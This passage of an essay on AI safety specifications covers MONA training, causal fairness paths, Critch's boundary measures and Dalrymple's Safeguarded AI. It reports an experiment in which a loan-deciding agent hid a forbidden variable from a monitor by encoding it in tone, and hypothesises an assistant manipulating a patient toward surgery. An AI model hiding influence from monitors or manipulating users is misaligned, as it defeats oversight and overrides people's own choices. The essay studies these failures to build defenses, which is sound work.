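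One of their experiments resembles the wording path in Ana's graph. An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the correct decision matched nationality every time but matched cash flow only 70% of the time.

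With ordinary training, the agent learned to convey nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it described a low ratio of debt to income. For an application identical except that the teacher was English, it warned of an extremely low margin. The monitor detected almost none of this. The researchers then changed only the nationality in the applications and kept the original correct answers. The agent's score fell sharply, which showed that nationality was influencing its decisions. The score of an agent trained with MONA did not change, and was about as high as an agent could get without using nationality.

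The monitor's penalty had not caused the agent to hide nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still expressed it through tone. They suggest that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. A designer therefore cannot assume that hidden influence appears only when open influence is penalized.

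MONA works only if the overseer's forecast does not depend on what happens. When the forecast came from running a fixed copy of the decision-maker and checking the result, agents again hid nationality in their summaries. Because the overseer must judge whether a plan looks good, the agent will not learn excellent plans the overseer cannot understand. For this reason, the 2025 paper advises against using MONA on the systems of its time and presents it as preparation for far more capable ones.

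*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated another of the original tests, in which an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice, and tried five ways of producing the overseer's approval. Agents with a learned approval signal have so far optimised too little, and the paper leaves open whether longer training would fix this or bring back the cheating. It also describes a dilemma for overseers of AI scientists. An overseer who approves experiments for reaching statistical significance encourages false discoveries, while one who checks only whether researchers followed the registered plan may be too strict to allow any discoveries.

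### Who draws the graph

MONA avoids listing variables by cutting off all later rewards, but path-specific rules require someone to draw a causal graph. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) counts this as an advantage because the graph makes explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. For example, two people who disagree about the Berkeley admissions case can at least identify which arrow they disagree about.

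*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to measure their closeness to the actual one. For example, someone must decide whether Ana would have booked in the same week and written to her assistant in the same mood if her diagnosis had been minor, and different answers can produce different verdicts on the same reply. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge related limits in their own method. They note that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables, and that deciding which variables are delicate is an ethical choice.

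### Effects that no experiment can identify

Even with a correct graph, experiments cannot always measure the effect along a particular path. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have needed without it. To answer this, the researcher must use each patient's pneumonia with AZT for the direct effect on survival, but their pneumonia without AZT for the effect on antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who changes their story.

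No experiment shows both values for one patient. Suppose two-thirds of patients get pneumonia with AZT and one-third without it. AZT might cause pneumonia in a third of patients and make no difference to the rest, or it might cause pneumonia in two-thirds and prevent it in the remaining third. Every trial would give the same results in both cases, but the effect along the chosen paths can differ. Avin and colleagues used a pair of models like this in their proof. They also proved that if the variables have no hidden common causes, experiments can identify every path-specific effect that lacks a recanting witness.

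Two later papers work around the problem. *PC-Fairness* (2019) calculates upper and lower bounds for effects that data cannot identify. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) splits a cause into components that an experimenter can set separately. It avoids mixing values from different worlds and considers only questions that a future randomised trial could answer.

Software engineers can build that split into a system. If one component of Ana's assistant finds the free day and another writes the sentence, a tester can give them letters with different diagnoses and see what each does. A single language model that reads one letter and writes the whole reply has no such separation. The method of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also has a recanting witness problem, because an agent's action changes ordinary parts of the world that then affect both the reward and the delicate variable.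 They note that designers can identify the effect in a simulation, under further assumptions. Ana's reactions are not simulated, so the designers would have to trust a model of them.

### Changing a diagnosis or a race

All these definitions compare a person with a version of that person who has a different attribute. Some statisticians think it makes no sense to speak of the effect of something nobody could manipulate. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, point out that analysing race as a cause requires specifying what "changing" someone's race means. Researchers can sometimes instead change the race a decision-maker perceives, for example by altering the name on a job application. The loan experiment similarly replaced one nationality with another in the text.

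A diagnosis falls between these cases. A tester can easily edit the hospital letter in Ana's files and see how the assistant depends on it. But her illness may also influence the assistant through her shorter emails, her cancelled dinners or a friend's worried message. Editing the letter leaves these unchanged, so the test can miss some of the illness's influence. To include it, the tester would have to guess how Ana's emails would have read if she had been well.

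### The cost of causal constraints

Nilforoshan and colleagues also object that causal constraints can harm the people they are meant to help. In their example, a college sees only applicants' race and test scores. Race affects educational opportunity, which affects scores both through real preparation for college and through other advantages such as test coaching. The college wants to forbid only the influence of race that bypasses preparation. If it applies this rule within every group of applicants with the same race and score, it must admit everyone with the same probability, so its best policy is a lottery.

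The proof starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission. The rule requires this chance to equal the average chance of the people they might have been if their race had differed along the forbidden path. An average can equal the highest value only if every value in it is equally high. In the example, any score could have become any other, so everyone in the other group must also have the highest chance. Repeating the argument for everyone else shows that all applicants have the same chance.

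Nilforoshan and colleagues proved a broader result that holds for almost every distribution of applicants under mild conditions. For any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness, there is another policy that everyone who values both graduation and diversity would prefer, however much weight they give to diversity. In their simulation, the college could have had more graduates and a more diverse class by dropping the constraint.

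The lottery depends on the details of the rule. If changing race shifted every score by the same amount, the college could avoid the lottery by using different thresholds for different groups. Some versions of the rule compare broader groups of applicants and also avoid the lottery, though their policies are typically still worse by the same standard. The result also depends on judging the rule by its outcomes. Someone who thinks Ana is entitled to keep her diagnosis private would expect her privacy to leave her employer worse off in some way, and would not see that as a reason to drop the rule.

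Agents can still face the same problem as the college, which cannot separate the permitted influence from the forbidden one because both reach it in a single number. Ana's assistant would face this problem if her only record of the appointment were a note reading "Monday, bad news, seeing the surgeon". Trusted code that returns only her first free day would keep the note away from the language model.

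### Variables nobody listed

Ana's graph includes only the two paths that came to mind. When the diagnosis is serious, her assistant might also take longer to reply, copy in a colleague, or install a tool that posts to a shared calendar. A test of the wording path would miss all of these. Leaving out a variable can also distort the estimated effects of the variables in the graph. If Ana's anxiety influences both when she books and how she phrases her requests, her appointment day and the assistant's tone may be correlated in past records even though neither affects the other. Chiappa and Gillam note that simple methods cannot estimate an effect when such a common cause is unobserved.

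For secrets, it is safer to list the permitted paths and forbid all others. A tester would hold Ana's first free day fixed, change her diagnosis, and compare everything the employer could observe. A difference too large or too consistent to be due to chance reveals a forbidden influence, even if nobody had thought of its path. The tester sets the free day directly, so no variable has to take two values at once. The test still depends on recording every output the employer can see, including the time of the reply.

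This approach works less well for an agent's influence on Ana herself. Almost everything the agent tells her affects her, including the news that her appointment has moved, and nobody could list every acceptable way for advice to change her mind.

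## Boundary respect as a safety specification for advanced AI

The relaxations so far have mostly concerned Ana's data, but a rule about boundaries would also protect her body and her power to make her own decisions. Critch's definition of a boundary comes closest to noninterference for a whole person because it measures what passes between a person and the world other than through perception and action.

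### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch first proposed boundaries informally, in July 2022. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a collection of writing on the subject, dates the mathematical version to that October. It treats the history of the world as a sequence of states, each depending only on the one before, and splits every state into four parts:

- the viscera *V*, meaning the person's interior
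- the active boundary *A*, which the interior mostly controls, such as speech and movement
- the passive boundary *P*, which the surroundings mostly control, such as what reaches the eyes and ears
- the environment *E*, which is everything else.

Critch then defines two quantities:

Infil = Agg over *t* of *I*((*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁); *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ)

Exfil = Agg over *t* of *I*((*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁); *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ)

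Here *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits that *Y* reveals about *X* to someone who already knows *Z*. Infiltration is what the environment reveals about a person's next interior state and next action, beyond what their present interior, action and perceptions reveal. Exfiltration is what the interior reveals about the next state of the outside world, beyond what the outside world and the person's visible behaviour reveal. If both are zero, the person and the world affect each other only through perception and action.

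Agg combines the figures for all the moments into one, for example by taking their average or their maximum. If a device tampers with Ana's brain once in a year, and the tampering carries one bit, then with one step per second the average is about 0.00000003 bits, while the maximum is one bit.

### What the conditioning permits

Suppose Ana has privately chosen between two treatments that seem equally likely to everyone else. If a scanner reads the choice from her brain, exfiltration is one bit. If she tells her doctor, exfiltration is zero, because the choice reaches the doctor through her speech, and the formula conditions on her speech. Critch's definition therefore permits some releases of information. In this it resembles "where" declassification, which allows secrets to leave only through a designated component.

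However, the definition permits more than consent would. The active boundary is whatever the interior mostly controls, so it includes a tremor in Ana's hand or the rhythm of her typing. If a capable AI infers an illness from the tremor, exfiltration is still zero.

The exfiltration formula also misses the leak in Ana's example. The hospital's database, which is part of *E*, already contains the day of her appointment. When her assistant tells her employer the day, the information moves within the environment rather than out of Ana. Even a scanner that read the day from her brain would add nothing to the measured exfiltration, because the formula conditions on everything outside her. Counting her calendar as part of her interior would not help much. Her assistant's access to it might then count as exfiltration, but its later message to her employer would not.

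The same conditioning creates a gap in the other direction, because the measure misses manipulation that works through the senses. Suppose an assistant tosses a coin to decide which treatment Ana should have. In one version, it sends a magnetic pulse into her brain that makes her choose that treatment. The coin determines her choice without passing through her senses, so infiltration is one bit. In another version, the assistant tells her a lie that it knows will persuade her. The coin still determines her choice, but anyone who knows what she heard learns nothing more about that choice from the coin, so infiltration is zero. Honest advice also scores zero, so the measure can't distinguish it from the lie.

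### The decision rule

Critch's definition of a living system has a further condition that might close this gap. The system must make decisions according to a rule that gives probabilities for its next interior state and action, based on its present interior, action and perceptions. The system survives as a decision-maker only if the rule continues to describe its behaviour accurately.

The condition separates crossing a boundary from violating it. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms called paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA. If one opens in a way that leaves the other's rule working, and that rule leads the other to open too, they cross a boundary without violating it. Surgery that Ana has chosen would meet the condition for the same reason.

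Persuasion also passes this test. A rule describing Ana may use everything except the environment as input, so if designers allow every such rule, one of them describes her perfectly exactly when infiltration is zero. The lie had zero infiltration, so her rule, which already includes how she responds to such lies, still describes her perfectly.

Designers could allow only rules that describe a careful person, who weighs evidence and isn't worn down by repetition. If someone manipulated Ana by exhausting her, her behaviour would then fit the rule badly. But this would build the designers' idea of a good decision into the definition, which Critch's version avoids. Critch's error function measures how well a rule predicts a person, not how well the person decides, so if Ana came to do whatever her assistant suggested, a very simple rule would predict her almost perfectly.

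### Which histories count

Both measures also depend on the probabilities assigned to possible histories of the world. In the magnetic pulse example, suppose Ana would choose the drug without the pulse and surgery with it. If the assistant sends the pulse with probability *p*, infiltration is the entropy of an event with probability *p*, which is one bit at *p* = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at *p* = 0.99. At *p* = 1 it is zero, because the pulse occurs in every history and knowing about it reveals nothing. An assistant that always tampers therefore scores better than one that tampers half the time.

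An uneventful world causes a similar problem. If a simulation contains one moving pattern and nothing disturbs it, many divisions of the world into inside and outside score close to zero, including arbitrary ones. A modeller can add disturbances to expose the bad divisions, but must then decide which disturbances are realistic. For Ana, that means deciding how often an AI would lie to her, which is something a safety specification is supposed to control.

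### Measuring flow under intervention

One possible repair is to measure what happens when someone changes the environment, instead of what an observer can predict from it. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish predictive transfer, which is how much knowing a source helps to forecast its target, from causal effect, which is how much changing the source changes the target.

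They compared the predictive and causal measures in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each update from their own state and their neighbours' states. In the automaton's regular background, each cell's past almost completely predicted its future, so the predictive measure showed almost no transfer from its neighbours. But changing a neighbour would have changed the cell, and the causal measure was as high there as in the busier regions. An assistant that controlled Ana in a perfectly regular way could go undetected by a predictive measure for the same reason.

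The causal measure comes from Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*. To find the flow from a source *X* to a target *Y*, an experimenter sets some other variables *S* to fixed values, which the formula marks with a hat, and then sets *X*:

*I*(*X* → *Y* | *ŝ*) = Σ *p*(*x* | *ŝ*) *p*(*y* | *x̂*, *ŝ*) log₂ [*p*(*y* | *x̂*, *ŝ*) / *p̄*(*y*)].

The sum runs over all values of *x* and *y*, and *p̄*(*y*) is the average of *p*(*y* | *x̂*, *ŝ*) over the values of *x*. The flow is zero if setting *X* never changes the distribution of *Y*. The full measure averages the flow over the values of *S*.

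Ay and Polani illustrate the difference with two cells that start in opposite states, 0 and 1. In one system, each cell copies the other at every step, while in another, each cell ignores the other and flips its own state. Both systems produce the same alternating sequence, so observation alone cannot distinguish them. If one cell is the person and the other is the environment, Critch's infiltration is zero in both systems. The flow under intervention is one bit when the cells copy each other and zero when they flip themselves.

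The formula still misses the assistant that always tampers, because it weights each value of *X* by how often that value occurs naturally. A source that never varies gives zero flow, whatever it does to its target. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, avoid this by having the experimenter toss a fair coin to decide whether to disturb the source. Their method gives one bit for the pulse, however often the assistant would have sent it.

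They also give an example in which a real influence scores zero. Suppose Ana would decide by tossing a fair coin, and a device reverses the result. Every decision is then the opposite of what it would have been, but the probability of each choice is still one half, so the information is zero. Noninterference for systems that make random choices misses such influences too, because it also compares only probabilities.

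*Quantifying causal influences (2012)* objects more generally that information flow and transfer entropy (the usual measure of predictive transfer) both violate natural requirements for a measure of causal strength, even in networks of three variables or fewer. It proposes measuring the strength of an arrow in the network by disrupting the arrow and calculating how much the probabilities change.

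None of these measures closes the manipulation gap. To isolate influence that bypasses Ana's senses, the experimenter must hold her perceptions fixed, which excludes persuasion from the measure. If her perceptions can vary, the measure includes persuasion but also honest advice. LuValle and colleagues found that information alone can't determine whether an influence is good, by constructing controllers with identical information scores and opposite results on the same task. Their method also requires the experimenter to choose the boundary between agent and environment, as do the methods for finding Markov blankets.

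Experiments on Ana would be even harder, because nobody may send pulses into her brain at random. Lizier and Prokopenko note that detailed knowledge of the mechanism, or observations that cover all the relevant combinations, can sometimes replace an experiment, but neither exists for a person's decisions.

### Dalrymple's injunctions

David Dalrymple (davidad) wanted to use Critch's boundaries in a formal safety specification for powerful AI. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he described the goal as formalising injunctions against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agreed that boundaries would not cover necessities such as clean water and air, which would need separate rules.

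Dalrymple's main example of what was missing is surgery. A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut through their skin to remove a tumour. An AI that protected boundaries too zealously would stop the surgeon, and the patient could do nothing to prevent it. A specification therefore needs what Dalrymple calls boundary protocols, which let people open their boundaries to others. He thought Critch's full vision of such protocols would be better than his own simpler version, but did not see how to work out its mathematics.

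In comments on another writer's post, *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Dalrymple answered a reader who had asked what counts as piercing a boundary. He said an act pierces a boundary if it makes the model that assumes the boundary predict worse relative to the best model that lets influences cross it. By this test, distracting someone by speaking to them probably doesn't pierce a boundary, and withholding a cure from a dying person definitely doesn't. Destroying all of someone's food almost surely doesn't either, so he wanted separate rules for necessities. Sealing someone inside their house with concrete probably does, because the model assumes that people can walk out into the street.

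Dalrymple was least sure about advertising. Exploiting a tendency that someone already has does not pierce their boundary, but showing them an advertisement that creates the tendency might, if the advertisement is unlike ordinary human influence. He called this a weak point of the concept and said it needed extra criteria against psychological harm, including superhuman persuasion. He suggested, among other things, forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Less capable AIs would inspect each proposed action and reject any they could interpret as a meaningful message. This would close the gap, but it would also forbid an assistant from giving Ana medical advice.

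### How much is a crossing, and whose boundary

A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* raised cases where it is unclear what counts as a boundary or a violation. Breathing near someone puts carbon dioxide into their lungs, and serving them wine puts alcohol into their blood. A rule that counted every molecule would forbid both, so a workable rule needs thresholds, and the reader doubted that one simple rule could set them all. The reader also asked when a fetus acquires a boundary of its own, and whether euthanasia always violates one. For property or towns, several boundaries may be reasonable, and people choose among them through law and custom.

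Another objection is that an AI could do terrible harm without crossing anyone's boundary. One reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* imagined someone who wants to hurt Steve and has an AI create and torture minds that Steve would care about, without telling him. Nothing reaches Steve, so no measure of flow across his boundary changes. Designers could add a rule against this, but the reader argued that an AI smarter than the designers would find harms they had not thought of.

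Another reader argued that no precise definition of a boundary can both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety. A narrow boundary leaves easy ways to hurt someone from outside. A boundary wide enough to include everything a person cares about overlaps with everyone else's, so people must cross it constantly, and only implied consent can then separate acceptable crossings from violations. Someone replied that nobody had proved this for every possible definition. The reader had described a pattern that fits the examples so far.

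A rule against crossing boundaries also doesn't limit an AI's power to cross them. Philosophers in the republican tradition distinguish between freedom from interference and freedom from domination. They hold that a person who depends on a master's goodwill is not free, even if the master never interferes. Infiltration is zero as long as a powerful AI leaves Ana alone. Capacity, the maximum flow over everything the AI could do, would reflect its power. But the surgeon holding the knife also has power to cross Ana's boundary, so a limit on capacity would need its own protocol for consent.

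### The programme in 2026

Dalrymple set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under its original 2024 thesis, the programme aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he wrote that frontier models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, so the programme no longer needed to train specialised AI systems and would instead expand its open-source tools for mathematical assurance. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a boundary whose designers have already specified the inputs and outputs.

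Nora Ammann has since become programme director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. The new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), prioritises cybersecurity and plans work until the end of 2027. According to the thesis, timely international agreement on putting powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. Its example of a safety specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to the system doing nothing. It does not define a personal boundary.

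A limit on harm is easier to state than respect for a boundary, but the two can conflict. Suppose an assistant gives Ana accurate advice, and she then declines an operation and dies sooner than she would have without the advice. A specification that counts her death as harm would count it against the assistant, even though the assistant only informed her.

Dalrymple's view of the problem has also changed. In *Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple argued that alignment was much easier than he had thought because recent language models had learned a coherent concept of what is good. In an interview, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad, 2026), he said that natural language was the best way for people to tell models how to behave, and he preferred a written constitution to hand-written reward specifications.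 He also described separate individuals as a useful approximation and located value in the overlap between them, which is in tension with drawing a boundary around each person.

His evidence came largely from his long conversations with models, and he agreed with Alfour that models still often try to deceive their users. He still thought it moderately likely that a good superintelligence would change the world in small steps, so that people could give informed consent to each one.

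### Advice from a far abler assistant

The four relaxations can be tested on a single case. Ana must choose between surgery and a drug. Surgery gives her a better chance of surviving, but she could lose her voice. Her assistant knows far more medicine than she does and can predict how she will respond to any sentence. Its developers unintentionally trained it with rewards for patients choosing surgery.

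Noninterference would require a user's decision to be the same whatever the assistant said, so the assistant could not advise her. Critch's measure of infiltration would be zero whatever the assistant said.

Ana could use endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification, to agree to trust certain statements, such as the survival rates for both treatments. But "90 in 100 patients survive" and "10 in 100 patients die" are the same fact, and the assistant would know which wording would move her towards surgery. Trusted code could prevent this by showing every patient the same table, but it could not tell her what living without her voice would be like. If she asked the assistant whether to endorse more statements, the party she needs protection from would influence her decision. Declassification can express that Ana gave permission, which is what the surgeon needs, but not that she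 gave it freely.

Limiting how many bits an assistant's advice can carry about a person's choice works worse. Suppose surgery is best for half of patients like Ana, and all of them follow the assistant's advice. An honest assistant's advice then carries one bit about each patient's choice. The advice of an assistant that always talks patients into surgery carries zero bits, because it never varies. A limit of half a bit would forbid the honest assistant and permit the manipulative one.

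Differential privacy could limit how much the assistant's reward changes the odds of Ana's decision. If she would choose surgery half the time with a neutral assistant, ε = 0.1 would allow the reward to raise that to at most about 55%. This limit is meaningful for one conversation, but after thirty conversations the total is ε = 3, which would allow about 97.5%. The limit also has to apply only to the reward. If it applied to everything the assistant knows, even the news that her tumour had spread could hardly change her decision.

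Causal paths make that choice explicit. Medical facts are allowed to influence Ana's decision through the assistant's advice, but the assistant's reward is not. Developers could test this without experimenting on her by training one version that is rewarded for surgery and another that is rewarded for the drug, giving both the same patients and questions, and comparing their advice. If each possible conversation has the same probability with both versions, the reward cannot have influenced Ana through anything they said. Of the four approaches, causal paths come closest to expressing that the assistant respected her decision.

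But both versions might share a fault and still pass the test. If their training data favoured surgery, both might fail to mention that the drug would spare Ana's voice. Two versions that sincerely aimed to keep her alive, and talked every patient out of caring about anything else, would also pass. The test shows that one influence is absent, but respect also requires Ana's decision to depend on what she values. A tester could look for this by comparing patients who have the same illness but different priorities. If those who would trade years of life for their voices choose surgery as often as the others, the assistant has probably overridden their priorities.

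That comparison needs a record of what each patient valued before the assistant began advising them, and Ana may not be able to tell afterwards whether it manipulated her. In the discussion under *Dialogue*, Dalrymple recommended that people talking to models insist on honesty and learn to spot increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour replied that someone who stops finding deceptions may only have reached the limit of what they can notice. The record would not settle every case, because people also consult doctors to find out whether their priorities make sense. If Ana arrives determined to keep her voice and leaves willing to risk it, someone still has to judge whether she learned something or the assistant wore her down.
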